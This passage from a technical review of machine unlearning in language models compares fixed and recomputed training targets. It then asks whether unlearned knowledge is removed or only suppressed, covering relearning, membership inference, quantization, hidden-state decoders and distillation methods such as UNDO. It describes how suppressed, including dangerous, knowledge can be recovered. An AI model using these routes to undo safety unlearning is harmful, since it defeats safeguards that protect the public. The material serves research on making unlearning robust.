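They also raise an objection that applies to deletion in general. Training directly against the correct answer can make it so unlikely that someone who compares the probabilities of several options could identify it. A model that never learned a person's birthday should give June a probability of about one in twelve, but deletion aims for zero and Unilogit for 0.00003. Both targets can therefore be lower than the probability from a model retrained without the birthday, and that difference can reveal the answer.

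### Frozen or moving targets

The unlearning methods UNDIAL, SHRED and the one in the code study keep their targets fixed during training, while Unilogit, Partial Model Collapse and Seo and colleagues' classifier method recompute them from the current model.

The choice between a frozen and a moving target can greatly change the result, even on a single question. Suppose small gradient steps, applied directly to the logits, reduce A's probability from 0.6 to 0.01. With a frozen renormalized target, training continues towards (0, 0.75, 0.2, 0.05). With a moving one, the model reaches about (0.01, 0.955, 0.029, 0.006), because the gradient raises B's logit fastest and nothing restores the original balance. This sharpens the rest of the distribution, although the method was meant only to delete A.

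Frozen targets have a different weakness because they come from the model as it was before unlearning. If B is a paraphrase of A, a frozen target keeps B at 0.75 however long training lasts. With a moving target, progress on other examples can also lower B. Vasilev and colleagues measured the targets' distance from the retrained reference's predictions on 100 samples from MUSE-News. Unilogit's targets moved closer during training, while UNDIAL's could not change. When they froze Unilogit's targets and adjusted its settings to match the original utility, it forgot less.

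This result conflicts with the code study, which reported collapse to the most frequent token with moving targets. The code study gives no figures for the collapse, and Vasilev and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on only one benchmark. Differences between the two studies could also explain the disagreement.

Unlike Unilogit, the code method truncates the distribution after deleting a token, keeping only the most likely remaining tokens, up to 80 per cent of the probability. In the four-answer question, this gives a frozen target of (0, 0.79, 0.21, 0). If the target moves, one gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises B's share of the remaining probability from 0.75 to 0.82. B alone then passes the 80 per cent threshold, so the next target gives it all the probability. Without truncation, Unilogit's distribution would sharpen more slowly. With frozen targets, leaving out truncation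 gave the worst results of the settings tested.

The methods also differ in what else the model trains on. In the MUSE-News comparison, the model trained with Unilogit also had to match the starting model's predictions on the articles it should keep, which gave it a frozen target for ordinary language. Seo and colleagues alternated deletion with training on gold labels. The code method trained only on the text to forget, so if a frequent token such as a line break was the runner-up at many positions, nothing would have stopped its probability from rising at all of them.

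RWKU provides a partial test, because Unilogit had no examples to keep there. It worked well at a low learning rate, but at a rate two and a half times as high, the score on related knowledge fell from 77.5 to 43.2 and the score on a reasoning test from 43.2 to 28.1. The model did not collapse to a single token, so a moving target can work without examples to keep, but the developer has to limit how far training goes. Longer training did less damage with SHRED's frozen targets in tests by Hu and colleagues, where utility on TOFU stayed within 0.02 over tens of thousands of extra steps. Frozen targets are therefore safer for a developer who has no examples to keep and no retrained reference to show when to stop, although moving targets can sometimes make the model forget more.

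## Is the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Most scores for unlearning measure a model's output. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) also use the output to decide when to stop training. They stop once the original token no longer dominates its most likely alternatives at enough positions in the text. If the original token has a probability of at most one half at 40 positions in a 50-token passage, the model's chance of reproducing the passage exactly is at most 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. That guarantee is strong but covers only exact reproduction, so the model might still answer a paraphrased question or relearn the passage after a few more training steps.

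Under a stricter definition, knowledge is removed if the unlearned model relearns it no faster than the retrained reference would, and inspection reveals no more of it than in the reference. Both conditions need the reference because any model learns something from further training and guesses some answers correctly.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
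| Relearning | trains the model briefly on some of the forget set | traces in the weights that speed up learning | the difference between memory and new learning, if there is no reference |
| Membership inference | compares the model's probabilities for forgotten and unseen text | signs that the text was in the training data | knowledge that does not affect those probabilities |
| Quantization | rounds the weights to fewer bits | forgetting that depends on small changes to the weights | knowledge hidden by large changes |
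| Probing | trains a small decoder on the model's hidden states | answers that later layers suppress | knowledge in a form the decoder can't read |

### Relearning from a few examples

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a relearning test using facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose a model has been trained to forget 100 people's birthdays. A tester retrains it on 80 of them and asks for the other 20. The 80 birthdays contain no information about the other 20, so if the model then does better than chance, information about them must still have been in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* as evidence that existing unlearning methods suppress abilities instead of removing them.

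Hu and colleagues ran a relearning test on SHRED, which deletes only the less predictable tokens of a passage from its self-target. The models had unlearned TOFU's 400 questions about 20 invented authors. The researchers trained each model on 40 of those questions for 200 steps and measured how much the average probability of the correct answers rose.

| Model | Rise in the probability of correct answers |
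|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's hidden states for the forgotten text in a random direction. Before the relearning test, NPO and RMU both gave the correct answers almost no probability, so a tester who looked only at the output would have thought both had worked. But in Hu and colleagues' main results, the same score was 0.294 for NPO and 0.823 for RMU, so the relearning test apparently used more strongly unlearned versions of both.

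The reference model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so its rise of 0.05 comes from what the 40 examples teach it. SHRED's rise was 0.15, which is 0.10 larger, so it fails the strict definition, although it comes much closer than the other two methods. The 40 questions are a tenth of the forget set, so even if SHRED went from zero to certainty on all of them, the average would rise by only 0.10. At least a third of its rise must therefore have come from questions that were not in the relearning data.

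That may reflect both memory and style. The score is the probability of the whole answer, including ordinary words. The reference model already writes answers in the TOFU style, because it trained on 3,600 questions about other authors. SHRED may have disturbed that style, since its answer in the birth-date example began with "The celebrated Author" instead of the author's name. Brief training could restore the usual wording and raise the score without bringing back any facts. Scoring only the names and dates would help separate the two explanations.

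The test's results are also easier to interpret than to generalise, because its authors are invented. Nobody wrote about them before the benchmark existed, so the reference model was never trained on them. But the tested model, which had only about a billion parameters, learned about them in a short round of fine-tuning. A fact about a real person may appear in thousands of documents, in many wordings, and connect to much else that a model has learned. Such a fact could be considerably harder to remove. TOFU's questions are also less independent than Deeb and Roger's facts, since an author's birthplace is a clue to the author's nationality. The reference model can use such clues too, which limits the problem.

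SHRED's result may not apply to Unilogit or Partial Model Collapse. Both recompute their targets as the model changes, and Partial Model Collapse trains on sampled answers, so they could leave different traces in the weights. Each method needs its own comparison with a retrained reference.

### Signs that the text was in the training data

A membership inference test tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Hu and colleagues report a score on which the retrained reference gets 0. A negative score means that the model still assigns the forgotten text a suspiciously high probability. A positive score means that it assigns the text a lower probability than text it has never seen, which also reveals that the text was in the training data.

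On MUSE-News, the original model scored −99.8 and SHRED −12.2, so SHRED covered 88 per cent of the distance to the reference. On MUSE-Books, it covered only about a third, from −57.5 to −37.9. The result also depended heavily on batch size. The news score reached about zero after some 10,000 steps with one or two passages per batch, but hardly changed with 32 passages and the same training time.

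A score of zero does not prove that the knowledge was removed. In those small-batch runs, the score rose steadily from −100 and passed the reference's level. Any method that moves from too familiar to too strange must cross zero, and a developer could stop there without having removed anything. Scholten and colleagues' objection to deletion concerns positive scores, while Unilogit's problem on MUSE-News was a negative score.

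Membership tests also look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, while a user may care about the facts in it. A model could show no such signs for an article and still answer questions about the events it describes.

### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In 2024 researchers found that this routine step can undo unlearning. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, explain the effect with the formula for rounding a weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

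Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

Suppose the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Storing each weight in four bits allows 16 levels, so the step is about 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, and the change disappears. Eight bits allow 256 levels with a step of about 0.006, so most of the change would survive. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding to four bits erases such changes.

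Ranjan and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.2-1B, using questions from TOFU. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten text on a scale of 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.0 at full precision.

| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained data | 42.4 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| NPO, with training on retained data | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
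| ReLearn (fine-tuning on augmented data) | 50.4 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| LUNAR (redirects hidden states) | 12.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |

Ranjan and colleagues' own method, FOM-UL, finds the layers where the forget set produces large gradients and the retained data small ones, and changes only those layers. Concentrating the update should make each change large enough to survive rounding. This partly worked. Four-bit rounding undid about a quarter of FOM-UL's forgetting, compared with 43 per cent of NPO's and all of gradient ascent's. But FOM-UL's score still doubled, and SURE, an earlier method that also updates only a small part of the model, did just as well at four bits.

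None of the methods in the table trains on an edited self-target, and there is some reason to worry about methods that do. The training signal from a renormalized target weakens as the answer disappears from the output, so training may stop when the weights have changed only slightly. SHRED also uses unedited copies of the model's predictions as targets at other positions, which keeps the model close to where it started. It would take direct measurements to settle whether this makes the forgetting fragile. Hu and colleagues trained SHRED with an 8-bit optimizer without any loss, but this reduced the precision of the values the optimizer stores during training, not of the finished model's weights.

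If a model still doesn't give the answer after quantization, that is fairly weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The test rules out only one way of hiding knowledge, and a method could pass it by making larger changes to the layers that suppress the answer.

### Reading the answer inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The last step turns the final hidden state r into logits by computing Wr + b. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a hidden state can contain information that does not affect the output.

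If moving the hidden state r along a direction v adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels the change. Adding 5 to all the logits in the four-answer question leaves the probabilities at (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02). A model could store a birth year along such a direction, and nobody could read it from the output. More generally, let ε measure how unevenly v moves the logits. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the information visible in the output is at most ε² times the variance of the stored signal, while the information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. Training could therefore make the output safe by changing W alone.

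The theorem shows only that this can happen. To find out whether it does, the researchers trained a small decoder on the hidden states of each layer, using 80 per cent of the forget set, and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The decoder writes its answer in words. RMU had looked safe under earlier probes, which only chose among options.

One question was when the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answer was 2004, but a decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct answer, 2005. With SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, and SAM, a variant meant to resist relearning, the models' answers were 2000 and 2001, and the decoder again gave 2005. Across news articles, invented authors and dangerous biology, the decoders generally recovered more information than appeared in the models' answers.

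It is unclear how much knowledge was left, because the main comparison is between each decoder and the same model's output. A decoder could also recover something from a retrained reference, because it learns the style of the answers and can exploit links between questions. Recovery of an exact year is harder to explain this way, though a single example might be a lucky guess. The methods tested were gradient difference (gradient ascent with training on retained data), NPO, SimNPO, RMU, SURE and SAM. None of these uses an edited self-target, so the leak has not been measured here for SHRED, UNDIAL, Unilogit or Partial Model Collapse. But all four train on outputs, and the theorem applies to any method that does.

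Reisizadeh and colleagues then built the decoder into training with a method called PARS, which repeatedly fits decoders to several layers and changes the model so that even the best decoder does badly. The next table shows the model's overlap with forgotten news articles before and after brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. The original model scored 56.3.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
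|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS relearned the least, so making the hidden states harder to read seems to have removed something that relearning would otherwise have used. The benefit was smaller elsewhere, and on TOFU, PARS and NPO ended with the same score after relearning. SimNPO finished well above the original model on the news articles, so fine-tuning taught it a good deal of text directly. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, so we can't tell how much of each rise came from memory rather than new learning.

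### The shape of what a model knows

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of knowledge that they could detect without training a decoder. They gave the model a question about Harry Potter and the same question with the identifying name replaced, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. The difference should contain mostly what the model associates with Harry Potter. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

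To measure scatter, the researchers divide the questions into ten groups, find each group's average direction and compute the mean squared distance between those directions. This equals 2 − 2c, where c is the average cosine between them, so it is 0 if the directions are all the same and about 2 if they are unrelated. Across ten language models, it averaged 1.2 higher for TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had learned about, than for Harry Potter.

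They then made three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, using gradient ascent, NPO, NPO with a KL penalty, RMU and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer other answers to the forgotten ones. Again, none of these methods trained the model on an edited version of its own predictions. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers had no overlap with the forgotten text, but the directions were almost as well aligned as before. RMU changed the directions more but did not erase the pattern.

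A scattered pattern does not show that the knowledge has gone, because the link between scatter and recovery depended on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery when an attacker put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). With related measures, more scatter went with more recovery when the attacker steered the hidden states (+0.48) or searched for an adversarial string of tokens (+0.45). No measure predicted membership inference. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt work only if there is one coherent direction to revive, while a search benefits from having many directions to try, though they did not test this. Gradient ascent also resisted the steering attack best, even though it left the geometry of at least one model nearly intact. An aligned pattern is still a reason to look further.

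### Copying a model that never knew

Every edited self-target is an estimate of what the retrained reference would have predicted. The remaining traces might come from errors in that estimate, in which case a better target would remove them. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the model a perfect target, the predictions of an actual reference.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. They trained a reference model with the same architecture on only the English half. They then trained the first model to match the reference model's probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. A second experiment used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and a reference model trained without multiplication or division.

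The two models in each pair now behaved almost identically. The researchers trained both on the forgotten material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best recovery at each point. The model that had once known Korean, or multiplication, relearned it much faster than the reference. They also trained a randomly initialized network on the same targets, and it learned the forgotten material about as slowly as the reference.

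The targets were the same for both students, and both matched them almost perfectly. The main difference was where the students started.

A model with two parameters shows how training can hide knowledge instead of removing it. Suppose the logit of the answer to be forgotten is the product of a memory m, which starts at 10, and a gate g, which starts at 1. The target is a logit of 0. The gradient on each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so the gate at first changes ten times as fast as the memory. If the steps are very small, m² − g² stays at 99, so training ends with g at 0 and m at √99, or about 9.95. The gradient is then zero because the output matches the target, but the memory has lost only about half a per cent of its value.

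If someone trains the answer back in, the logit moves at a rate proportional to m² + g², which is 99. For a fresh network with both parameters at 0.1, the same sum is 0.02, so the old network starts relearning about 5,000 times as fast. Real networks spread their knowledge over many parameters, and the gap in relearning speed is far smaller, but it has the same cause. Prediction minus target is zero for every setting of the weights that produces the target output, and gradient descent tends to stop at a setting near where it began.

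### Teaching a fresh model

A developer who already had the reference would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a model that had unlearned by ordinary means:

1. They suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the forget set.
2. They created a randomly initialized network of the same size.
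3. They trained this network to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the original training data, including the unwanted part.

The student, a fresh network, behaved like its teacher but relearned much more slowly. In some cases, its relearning curve came close to that of a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The student relearned slowly even though the teacher still contained the knowledge, because it learned only from the teacher's output. It also shared no weights with the teacher, and subliminal learning occurs mainly between models that have the same starting point.

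The method depends on how well the first step suppresses the unwanted skill in the teacher. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent respectively, and the student trained on the RMU teacher's outputs relearned the suppressed skills more easily. A student can learn whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal. If an edited target removes the day and month of a birthday but leaves the year, a fresh student will probably learn the year.

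The main advantage over filtering is that this method needs far fewer labels. To filter the data, someone has to label every document by whether it teaches the unwanted ability, then train a new model on the rest. Suppressing the ability took labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, and the distillation step used none. In these experiments, however, the fresh student took as many training steps as the original model. The method would therefore cost about as much as starting again, unless a company already planned to distil its model into another one, in which case it would add little cost.

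### Damaging the old weights

Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which they call UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. The student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

The student's weights stay unchanged when α is 0, and it starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. For values in between, the old weights shrink and gain some noise. The student then trains on the teacher's output until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has seen the training data once. With α at 0.6, the memory in the two-parameter example would shrink from 9.95 to 3.98. Ignoring the noise, the model would then relearn about a sixth as fast.

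In the real experiments, more damage likewise made models more resistant to relearning and took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as filtering and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. With α at 0.6, repair took about 35 per cent of the training data for the language model and 20 per cent for arithmetic. The amount of noise made little difference, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

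This comparison included UNDIAL, which lowers the original token's logit at every position. It also included SAM and a method that adds noise to the model's hidden states. UNDO gave the best combinations of retained ability and lasting forgetting after both 40 and 500 steps of relearning. UNDIAL leaves the old weights in place, so its result against UNDO is the most direct comparison between an edited self-target alone and a target combined with damage to the weights. But UNDO learned from a MaxEnt teacher, so the targets differed too. Training a damaged student on UNDIAL's targets would isolate the effect of the damage.

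UNDO did less well on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the relearning of dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, but other methods offered a similar balance between robust forgetting and general ability. The repair was the problem, because the researchers had the resources to train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of what Google had used to train the model.

| α | Score on a general knowledge test after repair |
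|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The test has four options per question, so random guessing would score 0.25. Lee and colleagues had to set α to 0.25, where most of the old weights survive. They expect a company with the full training data and more compute to cope with stronger damage. The smaller experiments make that plausible, but being wrong about it would have serious consequences.

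### Whether the old weights stay

Edited self-targets differ in which tokens' probabilities they lower, by how much, and whether they change during training. For removing knowledge, these choices seem to matter less than whether the network being trained keeps the weights that stored it. A network that had once had the knowledge could still recover it easily after training on a perfect target. Another network was trained on an imperfect target, the outputs of a model that only suppressed the knowledge, but it relearned slowly because it had never had the knowledge itself.

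SHRED is the best evidence that a model can keep its weights and still lose the knowledge. It relearned only 0.10 more than the reference. Perhaps a well-placed edit can reach the weights that store a fact, at least when the model learned that fact recently and from a few sentences. Korean made up half of the language model's training data, so there was much more to hide and little reason to expect the same margin. Running the SHRED test on independent facts from a model's original training would show whether its result depends on the invented authors.

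The argument applies only to targets that specify just the output, so it doesn't show that unlearning must start from new weights. A method can keep the old weights and also act on the hidden states, as PARS does with some success. But acting on hidden states doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. RMU does so too, and models trained with it relearned the most in Hu and colleagues' test.

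How much this distinction matters depends on what access people have to the model. People who can only send it prompts can't train it, round its weights or read its hidden states, so suppression may be enough if it also withstands adversarial prompts. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can do all three.
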